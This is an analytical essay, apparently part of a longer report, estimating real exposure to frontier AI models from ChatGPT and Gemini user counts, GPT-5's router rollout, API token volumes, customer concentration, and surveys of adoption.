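Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to launch GPT-4.5 to Plus and Pro users together but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run the model, and would add tens of thousands the following week, NBC New York reported. All Plus users had GPT-4.5 by 5 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025). They could send it 50 messages a week, compared with 80 every three hours for GPT-4o, Android Authority reported. GPT-4.5 remained too expensive to offer for free, and was still open only to paying users when OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced its coming retirement from ChatGPT in May 2026.

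Free users may not have missed much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query, where 50% would have meant no preference. GPT-4.5 also wasn't clearly the company's strongest model. It had broader knowledge than o3-mini, a small reasoning model, but scored 37% on AIME, a competition mathematics test, while o3-mini scored 87% when run at high reasoning effort. From late 2024, "OpenAI's strongest model" could mean different models for different tasks, which makes it harder to count how many people were using it.

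Google's launch of Gemini 3 appeared to be the widest of the five. Earlier Gemini models had taken weeks or months to reach Google's most-used products, Cai reported for Reuters, but Gemini 3 was in Search on the first day. There, it was available only in AI Mode, a chat-like search page, and only to subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai also mentions two billion monthly users of AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, but they were not the new model's audience. People could use Gemini 3 for free only in the Gemini app, where they had to select "Thinking" from a menu, according to Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*. Google held back Deep Think, a stronger mode, for further safety testing and planned to offer it only to Ultra subscribers.

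### User numbers grow on a different schedule

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024, over 400 million in February 2025 and 500 million at the end of March. In early August 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that it was on track for 700 million, four times the figure of a year before (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI reported 800 million in October.

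These numbers are reasonably consistent. A quarter of 700 million is 175 million, slightly below the 200 million that OpenAI reported later in August 2024. Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users, over 4x from last year* adds that annual growth had been 2.5-fold a year earlier. That would put August 2023 at about 70 million, which is plausible given Altman's figure of 100 million for that November. However, all the figures come from OpenAI, which chose when to publish them.

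ChatGPT's user growth doesn't closely follow the flagship launches. ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users between February and the end of March 2025, when OpenAI's newest chat model was open only to subscribers. It gained another 100 million in about two months between August and October, after OpenAI had given everyone GPT-5. Two intervals between round numbers are weak evidence, but they show no sign that people were joining ChatGPT mainly for its strongest model.

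Samaa TV also reports that users were sending over three billion messages a day, or a little more than four for each of 700 million people. Many people use ChatGPT only on some days, and a small group surely sends far more than the average, but a typical user probably stayed well below the limit of ten messages every five hours. For most free users of GPT-5, the message cap therefore mattered less than which version of the model ChatGPT picked to answer them.

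### One name for several models

Before August 2025, ChatGPT offered paying users a menu of models that included GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. Free users could get a reasoning model by selecting "Think Longer", but most didn't know that OpenAI had more capable models, according to Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone*.

OpenAI meant GPT-5 to spare users from choosing a model. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for harder ones, and a router that selects one of them for each request. The selection was based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how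 often the answers were correct. Once users reached their usage limits, a mini version of each model handled further requests.

William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that engineers had used routing to combine models since about 2018, and that outsiders couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had used a router too. The new step was openly applying one to hundreds of millions of people who had, until then, nearly always got the same model.

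GPT-5 reached free users on the same day as Plus and Pro subscribers, and a week before Enterprise and Edu customers. But the plans included very different amounts of reasoning. Free users could send GPT-5 Thinking one message a day, and Plus users could send it 200 a week, according to PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users*. Messages that the router sent to Thinking automatically didn't count towards the 200. Pro subscribers had no fixed limit, and they also got GPT-5 Pro, which reasons for longer. Outside experts preferred its answers to those of GPT-5 Thinking on 68% of difficult prompts.

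In its post, OpenAI promised to put "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", but most of the evidence it gave was for the reasoning model. OpenAI said in a note under the benchmark results that it ran the models at high reasoning effort, the upper limit of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The finding that GPT-5 equalled or beat experts in about half of a set of work tasks was also for GPT-5 "when using reasoning". A free user who asked for a recipe and got a reply from the fast model was using GPT-5 too, but not the system that produced those scores. The fast model was still an improvement on GPT-4o. OpenAI found that about 45% fewer of its answers contained a factual error when the models could search the web.

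### The first week

The router was out of action "for a chunk of" launch day, Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". People who tried the new flagship in ChatGPT that day may well have judged it by its weaker model, with no label showing which model had answered. Altman promised to show this more clearly, make it easier to request reasoning by hand, and adjust the point at which the router switched.

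The rollout was also slow. A day after launch, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* reported that its writer had GPT-5 on his iPhone but still had GPT-4o on his Mac and on the web. Altman blamed the scale of the change and said API traffic had roughly doubled in 24 hours. So for at least a day, some of the 700 million people counted as having access to GPT-5 did not have it, and others had only its fast model.

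OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, although Pro subscribers could keep them for 60 days, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5*. Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the biggest complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum was the loss of GPT-4o. The model was then fifteen months old, and OpenAI gave it back to Plus users within about a day. VentureBeat reported that the following week OpenAI made GPT-4o available to all paying users without requiring them to change their settings, restored o3 and two other models, and added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. Altman expected that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

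Forum posts don't show how many people felt this way, and satisfied users seldom write them. But OpenAI responded to the complaints by reversing a central part of its launch within a week. Some users had grown fond of GPT-4o's manner, and VentureBeat mentions a plan to make GPT-5 "warmer". GPT-4o did worse than GPT-5 on nearly every test OpenAI published, but the tests didn't measure what these users liked about it, so they weren't necessarily wrong to want it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI gave final notice on 29 January 2026, fifteen days before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

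The heaviest users had a more practical complaint, which was that GPT-5 reduced how much they could use reasoning models. Under the old limits that Android Authority lists, a Plus subscriber could send 100 messages a week to o3, 100 a day to o4-mini-high and 300 a day to o4-mini, or 2,900 a week in total. At launch, GPT-5 replaced these with 200 messages a week to Thinking, plus any that the router sent there automatically. Within a week, OpenAI had raised the limit to 3,000 a week. That is close to the old total, so OpenAI may simply have been restoring what people had before.

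### How many people used a reasoning model

On 10 August, three days after the launch, Altman gave the best figures available on how the router changed people's use of ChatGPT. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, he wrote, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) remarked on how few people had been using the old menu to switch from GPT-4o to a more capable model.

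The old figure for Plus is the most surprising of the four. These users paid $20 a month and could choose stronger models, yet about 93% of them used none of those models on a given day. Some of this must have been habit or confusion about the names, but people also had decent reasons to stay on the default. Reasoning models are slow, and the best of them, o3, had a weekly limit that encouraged people to save it for something important. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it warned that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common tasks because the new model couldn't yet search the web or read files.

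A rough calculation turns the shares into numbers of people. About 35 million people paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, some 5% of weekly users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025), which carries a Reuters story on another outlet's reporting. (Reuters could not verify the number.) Taking 700 million weekly users leaves 665 million who did not pay. If Altman's shares applied to all of them, the number of people using a reasoning model each day after the launch was

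$$0.07 \times 665 + 0.24 \times 35 = 46.6 + 8.4 \approx 55 \text{ million.}$$

The same calculation for the days before the launch gives at most

$$0.01 \times 665 + 0.07 \times 35 = 6.7 + 2.5 \approx 9 \text{ million.}$$

The number of people using reasoning on a given day rose at least sixfold, to about 8% of weekly users. Subscribers were more than three times as likely as free users to use it, but free users made up about 85% of the people using it because there were so many more of them.

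This calculation is flawed because it applies Altman's figures, which are shares of users each day, to everyone who used ChatGPT in a week. He didn't say exactly which users the percentages covered, but the natural reading is 7% of the free users who were active that day, and fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a whole week. If half of the weekly users were active on a typical day, a proportion chosen only for illustration, about 27 million people would have used a reasoning model each day, not 55 million.

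The daily figure of 27 million could also be too low as a count of people who used a reasoning model at some point in the week. The weekly total could be anywhere from 27 million, if the same people use one every day, to about 190 million, if different people do each day. Altman's figures aren't enough to narrow this range. The sixfold increase is more reliable than the totals before and after it, because halving the audience would halve both.

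Several smaller problems remain. The 35 million includes Pro subscribers, whom Altman's figure for Plus leaves out, and the calculation counts about five million business users as free users. Full reasoning was still reaching free users that week, so the share of them using it may have risen further. It may also have fallen later, since curiosity about a new model tends to wear off. "Using a reasoning model" could also mean getting a single answer, perhaps from the mini version.

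The increase shows how much the default matters, because people's needs can't have changed that much in three days. It doesn't show that 46 million more people were doing harder things with ChatGPT, since many of them presumably asked what they would have asked anyway and waited a little longer for the reply. Some got a better answer, while others probably had questions that the fast model could have handled just as well.

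### OpenAI takes the router away from free users

In December 2025, four months after introducing the router, OpenAI removed it for free users and Go subscribers and made GPT-5.2 Instant, its fast model at the time, their default. These users could still select reasoning manually. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

Wired first reported the rollback, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes its report. A source familiar with the matter told Wired that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a difficult question and many people won't wait. Daily users are one of OpenAI's main measures of success. OpenAI's own explanation was that feedback had shown free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and it said the router might return for them once the technology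 had improved.

The Decoder points to cost as another likely reason. Each question the router sent to the reasoning model cost OpenAI more to answer, and free users paid no subscription fees to cover the extra cost.

It is hard to tell how much each reason counted. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro, which fits the cost explanation well, since slow answers should annoy paying customers too. But people who pay may bring harder questions and be more willing to wait. There is also separate evidence that speed mattered. According to its release notes, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its lighter settings in January 2026, after observing that users preferred faster responses. That decision had little to do with free users, because the model was mainly for subscribers. The claim about daily users is the weakest evidence, since it rests on a single unnamed source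 and includes no number, but it is plausible and consistent with OpenAI's own account of what users preferred.

The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better instead of giving in to their impatience. That may be a lot to ask of someone with a simple question. A router that used the slow model only for questions that needed it would have satisfied both sides, but OpenAI evidently didn't have one good enough.

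The removal may have reduced safety, because the router had also been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which handled them better. OpenAI answered that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored higher on safety benchmarks. According to the release notes, OpenAI had already begun directing such conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant in October, before the rollback, after finding that it handled them as well as the reasoning model.

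If the removal pushed the daily share of free users who used reasoning back to Altman's "before" figure of less than 1%, the rough method above implies that the total fell by about 40 million people, from 55 million. The share may not have fallen that far, because some people had learned by then that reasoning existed and was worth asking for.

### From a user count to exposure

Between 4 and 10 August 2025, ChatGPT's weekly audience can't have changed by more than a few percent, yet the number of people using a reasoning model each day rose at least sixfold. In December that number probably fell, while the audience was growing. Weekly totals alone would not have revealed either change. In the formula for expected harm, $N$ stayed nearly constant in August while $m$, the share of users who have the model in question, jumped. In December the two probably moved in opposite directions.

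ChatGPT's user count gives an upper bound on how many people use a particular model, often a very high one. When GPT-4.5 came out, ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users, but only Pro subscribers could select the model. Even in July, after five more months of growth, Plus and Pro subscribers together made up about 5% of users. GPT-5 Pro was available to a similarly small group. Estimating a model's exposure also requires knowing which plans include it, which model is the default, and how many users switch from the default. OpenAI publishes the first two. It has disclosed the third only in passing, in a post by its chief executive during a difficult launch.

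The small share of free users who chose the "Thinking" option is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because someone with a harmful project has every reason to select it. Such a person is limited by availability, which GPT-5 widened considerably. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 Thinking could help a novice do severe harm, but treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It then gave free accounts one message a day with the model if they selected it themselves, and sold 200 a week, soon 3,000, for $20 a month. At those prices, protection against a determined user had to come almost entirely from OpenAI's safeguards. It trained the model to withhold dangerous detail, ran automated monitors on its conversations, and closed the accounts of people who tried to get around these protections.

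## 2023–2026: What API traffic figures count

Many people use frontier models only within coding tools or customer-service systems, which send requests to the models through an API. The user counts for ChatGPT and Gemini don't include these people.

OpenAI and Google mainly report API traffic as the number of tokens they process per minute. Google's figure more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026, while the Gemini app's monthly users rose by about half. Some of the growth in tokens comes from new use, but a good deal comes from models reading and writing more text for each task.

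### Thirty-two billion tokens a minute

Altman told OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025 that the company's API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, up from about 300 million in 2023. OpenAI (2026) put the rate at more than 15 billion when it announced a funding round on 31 March 2026. Google gives its investors a similar figure every quarter, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists the last five quarterly figures.

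A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 16 billion tokens a minute comes to about 690 trillion a month.

| Announced | Company | Tokens a minute | Tokens in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | 6 billion | 260 trillion |
| October 2025 | Google | 7 billion | 300 trillion |
| February 2026 | Google | Over 10 billion | 430 trillion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Over 15 billion | 650 trillion |
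| April 2026 | Google | Over 16 billion | 690 trillion |
| July 2026 | Google | About 22 billion | 950 trillion |
| October 2026 | Google | Nearly 32 billion | 1,380 trillion |

Google's rate doubled about every five and a half months over this period. OpenAI's grew at a similar pace in the months when both can be compared, 2.5-fold from October to March against 2.3-fold for Google from October to April. (Google reports 40% growth for the latest quarter, although 32 is 45% more than 22. Rounding can explain the difference, since going from 22.5 to 31.5 is a rise of exactly 40%.)

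These figures are imprecise. The monthly column is calculated as if each rate were an average, so it will be too high if a company picked a busy hour. OpenAI refers only to "our APIs", so its figure may or may not include the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Microsoft's cloud. Models also split text into tokens differently, so OpenAI's 15 billion and Google's 16 billion may represent quite different amounts of text.

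### The rest of Google's tokens

In May 2026 Google reported 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month for all its products. The API figure from a few weeks before, 690 trillion a month, is 22% of that. The share was about the same in October 2025, when Google's chief executive, Pichai (2025), reported 1.3 quadrillion a month in total and 7 billion a minute through the API, which works out at 23%.

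Google has not published a breakdown of the other 2.5 quadrillion, but its own products must account for most of it. By July the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users and AI Mode in Search had over a billion, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In June, more than 140 million people used a YouTube feature that answers questions about videos. Google's engineers also use AI agents to write software, though it isn't clear whether the total includes their work.

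AI Overviews, the search summaries people get without asking for them, probably use a large share of Google's token total. For illustration, if Google produced five billion summaries a day and the model processed 5,000 tokens for each, mostly text from the web pages it summarises, that would make 750 trillion tokens a month, more than all of Google's API customers were using in April. Google could raise its total considerably by showing summaries on more searches, even if nobody chose to use AI more.

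The API figure is better evidence of demand because customers outside Google chose to send the requests. At the October 2026 rate, Google's API customers use more tokens in a month than all of Google's products did a year earlier.

### Why tokens grow faster than use

For work that people start, the total is a product of four things:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{people} \times \text{tasks per person} \times \text{calls per task} \times \text{tokens per call}$$

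Only the first two are what most people would mean by use. The last two have grown a lot since 2024.

Tokens per call rose partly because of reasoning models. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports that even "Hi" can set off dozens of processing steps in a reasoning model. It cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Google's total token count across all products had grown more than 20-fold in a year. If every request had become 17 times as long, a 20-fold increase would have required only about 18% more requests. This is an extreme case, because many requests still went to models that didn't reason. If only a quarter of requests had lengthened that much, the average request would have become five times as long, and the same increase would have required four times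 as many requests.

Inputs have grown as well. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to models from many providers through one API. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens. The average request grew from about 1,500 tokens of input to over 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 tokens to 400. At those averages, the same number of requests would use nearly four times as many tokens. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of traffic at the start of 2025 and more than half by the end of the study.

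OpenRouter's sample is large but unusual. Google's API alone was processing 100 trillion tokens every ten days that autumn. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to compare models or switch between them easily, so a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI wouldn't appear in the data. OpenRouter also earns money when developers spread their spending over many models, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it, so both had reason to publish a study showing a varied and fast-growing market. Those interests matter more for the study's account of where the market is going than for its figures on request length, which are simple counts.

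Agents raise the number of calls per task. An agent that fixes a fault in a program calls the model, runs a command, adds the result to its record and calls the model again, usually re-sending the whole record, as chat software does with a conversation. If the record starts at $S$ tokens and grows by $a$ tokens at each step, the model reads this many tokens in $n$ calls:

$$nS + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,a$$

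Take 20,000 tokens of code to start with, 2,000 more at each step, and 50 calls. The model reads 3.45 million tokens, as many as in 6,900 chat questions of 500 tokens each. If the job takes 100 calls instead, the model reads 11.9 million tokens, more than three times as many. The person still made one request. (Discounts for repeated text make the bill rise more slowly than the count.)

An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the same pattern among Anthropic's customers, who were deploying more agents to complete more steps and using more tokens per task.

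### Tokens as a measure of work

The Decoder concludes that Google's figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month mostly reflects computing effort and is weak evidence of how much people use the products or benefit from them. This seems right, since the total includes search summaries that users didn't request. The article also notes that growth slowed over the summer of 2025, with the monthly total rising from 980 trillion in June to 1.3 quadrillion in October. Growth then averaged about 14% a month, roughly twice the summer's pace, bringing the total to 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026.

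The case for API tokens as a measure of work is stronger, since customers pay for them, including reasoning text they may never see. A business that pays for two million tokens to fix a fault presumably wants that work done. OpenAI goes further, arguing that each new generation of models makes each token "more intelligent than before", and so makes AI useful for more complex work. If so, token counts could understate how much more work models are doing, because a 2023 model could not have finished some of the jobs that agents now do, however many tokens it used. OpenAI was not a neutral source, since it made this argument while announcing $122 billion of new investment, but the argument is reasonable.

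Paying for tokens shows that customers expect something useful but doesn't show that they got it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which put their cost savings from AI below 10%. Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Savings are only one possible benefit, though, and a company might spend more on AI to produce something it couldn't make before.

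Revenue gives a rough check on the token figures. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about software companies, calculated that Google's API traffic grew 52-fold in 2025, from about 8.3 trillion tokens a month in December 2024 to 430 trillion. (He calls the later figure an annualised rate, but it is a monthly total.) Pichai (2026) reported in *Q4 earnings call* that Google's revenue from products built on its generative models was nearly five times as high in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. If the two figures cover roughly the same business, Google's revenue per token fell by about 90%. Part of that fall is due to cheaper computing, since Google reduced the unit cost of running Gemini by 78% over 2025. The 90% is only approximate because the revenue also includes products that Google doesn't sell by the token. Still, the fivefold rise in revenue is a better starting point than the 52-fold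 rise in traffic for estimating how much more customers valued these models in 2025.

API traffic also depends on supply. Pichai said Google was still "supply constrained" in July 2026, so some of each quarter's increase probably came from new data centres serving demand that already existed.

### How fast developers move to a new model

A developer can sometimes change models by editing a single name in a program. Checking that nothing else breaks takes longer.

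Altman said OpenAI's API traffic had about doubled in the 24 hours after GPT-5 launched, which is the most dramatic figure on switching. It shows that developers were quick to try the model, but it is hard to conclude much more. Altman didn't say whether "traffic" meant requests or tokens, and GPT-5 is a reasoning model. If developers had moved half their work to a model that used three times as many tokens for the same requests, the token count would have doubled without any new requests. Many developers probably also ran old and new models side by side for a day or two to compare the answers. The figure also covers only the first day, so it doesn't show what developers were using a month later.

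Products with embedded models can take longer to switch to a new one. In the same week, 9to5Mac reported that Apple would move the ChatGPT features built into its devices to GPT-5 starting with iOS 26, its next major software release. iPhone users had to wait for that release to get GPT-5 through those built-in features.

Google's evidence covers a longer period. Pichai reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro had been adopted faster than any other Google model, and that since its launch in November it had consistently processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If he was comparing the two over the same weeks, the new model processed three-quarters of their combined tokens, which would be a very quick change. He may instead have compared each model's first few months, in which case the figure is only weak evidence of switching, because Google's total traffic had grown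 so much between the two launches.

The OpenRouter study found that some of a model's earliest users stayed with it much longer than later users did. It suggests that these users had a problem no earlier model could solve, and had little reason to switch once they had built something that worked. This fits the other evidence fairly well. Developers may try a new model within hours and still leave much of their existing work on the old one, especially when the old one is cheaper.

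They often choose a new model that is not the strongest. In July, Pichai said Google's "workhorse" Flash models were in heavy demand because of their balance of performance and cost. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the event. Neither Google nor OpenAI breaks its API total down by model.

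### A few hundred very large customers

API use is heavily concentrated. Pichai (2026) reported in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April that 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months, and that 35 of them had reached 10 trillion. For a company with 10,000 employees, a trillion tokens a year is about 300,000 words per employee every working day. Nobody reads that much, so software is doing nearly all of the reading and writing.

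These numbers are enough for a rough lower bound on concentration. Thirty-five customers with at least 10 trillion tokens and 295 with at least one trillion used 645 trillion or more between them. If Google's traffic rose in every quarter, then even at each quarter's final rate its API can't have processed much more than 5.3 quadrillion tokens over those twelve months. The 330 customers therefore accounted for at least 12% of it. Google had said in February that more than 120,000 enterprises used Gemini, so this was about 0.3% of them. Their real share was probably much higher than 12%, since the calculation gives each customer the smallest possible amount and the API the largest. (It also assumes that Google counts customers' tokens and API traffic in the same way.)

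The number of trillion-token customers rose from nearly 150 in October 2025 to 330 in April 2026 and nearly 500 in July. Part of this increase reflects tasks using more tokens, which moves customers past the fixed threshold even if they do no more tasks.

Usage thresholds are comparable only when they cover the same period. Microsoft had over 250 customers on course to use a trillion tokens a year, while Google had nearly 350 that each used more than 100 billion in December 2025 alone. Google's threshold is equivalent to 1.2 trillion tokens a year, so the two companies were describing customers of about the same size. Tunguz suggests that Microsoft's largest customers are much heavier users, but this compares a yearly threshold with a monthly one.

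Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus reports customer concentration by revenue. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an early report on the filing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, puts that at about $550 million each and repeats a guess by some investors that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both are coding tools that offer models from several companies. If the guess is right, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers that serve a great many programmers, and either could move a large amount of traffic at once by changing which model it favours.

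Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, although the top five made up about a quarter. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, counts nearly 2,000 customers paying at least $1 million a year and 250 paying at least $10 million.

Revenue is a poor substitute for token counts when comparing companies because they record it differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies. When a cloud partner sells a dollar's worth of tokens, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A company that sold $1 billion of tokens directly and another $1 billion through a partner would report $2 billion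 in revenue under Anthropic's method and $1.2 billion under OpenAI's.

### Beyond the customer list

Most of the people an API reaches use it through products built by its customers. Pichai reported in February that Gemini is used by over 80% of the 100 largest companies that sell software by subscription, including Salesforce and Shopify. A shopkeeper who uses a writing tool in one of these companies' products may be using Gemini without knowing it. Google's count of enterprises includes the software company but not the shopkeeper.

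Not all these people should be counted in a frontier model's reach, because the software company decides which model answers them. For a short product description, it has good reason to choose a cheap one. The app may also allow only certain tasks. A customer list therefore greatly understates how many people use some model from Google or OpenAI, and shows very little about how many can use the best one.

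OpenAI has started to make chat and API use harder to distinguish. 赛博禅心 reports that since late September 2026, people have been able to sign in to 16 partner companies' products with a ChatGPT account and use their own ChatGPT allowance there, so an app's developer no longer has to pay for the model.

Other users get access through resale that the developers forbid. Middlemen open accounts and sell the use of them to people who can't sign up themselves or don't want to do it under their own names. This gets around country restrictions. It also makes the number of accounts a poor guide to the number of users, because one account may serve hundreds of strangers and a single organisation may control thousands of accounts.

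In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic ordinary user could easily reach. Anthropic also reported that one of the laboratories redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Few ordinary developers could move so much established work that quickly, because unlike someone collecting answers, they have products that the change could break.

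According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Fried, customers who broke the company's policies or terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Together, they brought in at least as much as a typical top-five customer, since the five largest averaged about 5% each. Some outside experts think much of this money came from distillation, but the category would also include other violations, such as use from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying rivals' progress as copying, but exaggerating in a prospectus is risky, and admitting that up to 7% of revenue comes from forbidden use could deter investors.

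How much ability one model gains from another through distillation is uncertain. The rival still needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it, and outsiders can't easily tell what that model learned from Claude's answers and what it would have learned anyway. Any ability it does gain can reach people Anthropic would never have accepted as customers, especially if the rival publishes the model's weights.

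## 2024–2026: Surveys of use and the dispute over how far AI has spread

User counts and token totals come from the companies that sell AI, and they give little information about what people do with it. Researchers have therefore surveyed workers, tracked households' web browsing and asked people to share their chat histories. Nearly all of this evidence shows that a great many people use AI, most of them lightly. The dispute is over whether AI is spreading unusually fast or is only in the easy first stage of a slow process.

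### Faster than the personal computer

The best-known claim that AI spread quickly comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they surveyed over 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024 and found that 39.6% used generative AI, at work or elsewhere. To compare this with the adoption of older technologies, they modelled their questions on a US government household survey that had begun asking about computers in 1984. For example, they adapted a question about using a computer "for your job" to ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

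Years are counted from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. About 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, and 25% used computers for their jobs after three years. The gap was much wider outside work, where 34% used generative AI and 5% used computers. The internet had reached about 20% of people after two years, half the figure for generative AI.

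The start dates are debatable, and the economists chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. Starting in 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, would make the PC look even slower. An earlier start for generative AI would weaken the claim. Developers could apply to use GPT-3 in 2020, though hardly anyone would call that a mass-market product.

AI's lead has grown since then. The share of working-age adults using generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). The internet took about seven years to reach 60%. The share using AI at work had reached 45% by May 2026, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a St. Louis Fed column by the same economists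 and Tyler Schumacher.

These series start higher than the original survey because the economists revised their estimates. The journal version, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), puts late-2024 use at 45% instead of 40%. It also finds that AI spread faster at work than the PC did, while the working paper found that it spread only as fast. The revision equals about seven months of growth at the series' average pace, so small differences between dates don't mean much. It is still far smaller than the gap between adoption of AI and adoption of the PC or the internet.

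People often object that AI was cheap to try, while a PC cost thousands of dollars. Supporters of the fast view can reply that high cost was one reason older technologies spread slowly, so if AI doesn't have that problem, it should spread faster. Bick and colleagues also found that AI's early users at work resembled the PC's, with college graduates about twice as likely as other workers to use either. The PC went on to change office work a great deal. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* adds that new technologies in general have been spreading faster over time, so some of AI's speed continues a trend that long predates it.

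### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. They take AI seriously, comparing it to electricity, but divide the spread of a technology into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that better models speed up the first stage and perhaps the second, but that most of the economic effect comes in the fourth, which takes as long as people need to change how they work together.

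Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt factories around production lines, with a motor at each machine, and retrained workers and managers. Air traffic control, an example they added later, still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, even though everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay.

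On this view, a survey that counts users measures the very beginning of the third stage. Narayanan made the point on a slide for a World Bank conference, which compares the 40% of US adults who used AI with the 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours it assisted. Both numbers come from Bick and colleagues, who asked workers how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long on those days. Someone who used it for half an hour on two days of a 40-hour week would count as a user, but AI would have assisted only 2.5% of her hours.

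Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives an example of how a user count can hide what people use AI for. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The essay also explains why adoption feels sudden. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for PC prices and connection charges to fall, and had time to learn about it at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

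In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, published in May 2025, the technology analyst Evans noted the same gap between weekly and daily use. He found 30% adoption in two years impressive, but wondered why so few weekly users came back every day if the product was free, needed no new hardware and was as transformative as people hoped.

Parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument now look weak. They wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million users to only 200 million in a year, which they took as evidence that growth slows once curious people have tried it. The first figure is an estimate of monthly users and the second a count of weekly users, so the comparison understates the growth. More importantly, ChatGPT was growing faster by the time the essay appeared. They also cited the tiny share of users who chose reasoning models, but that share rose several-fold within days when OpenAI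 changed the default, so habit was evidently a weaker barrier there than they supposed.

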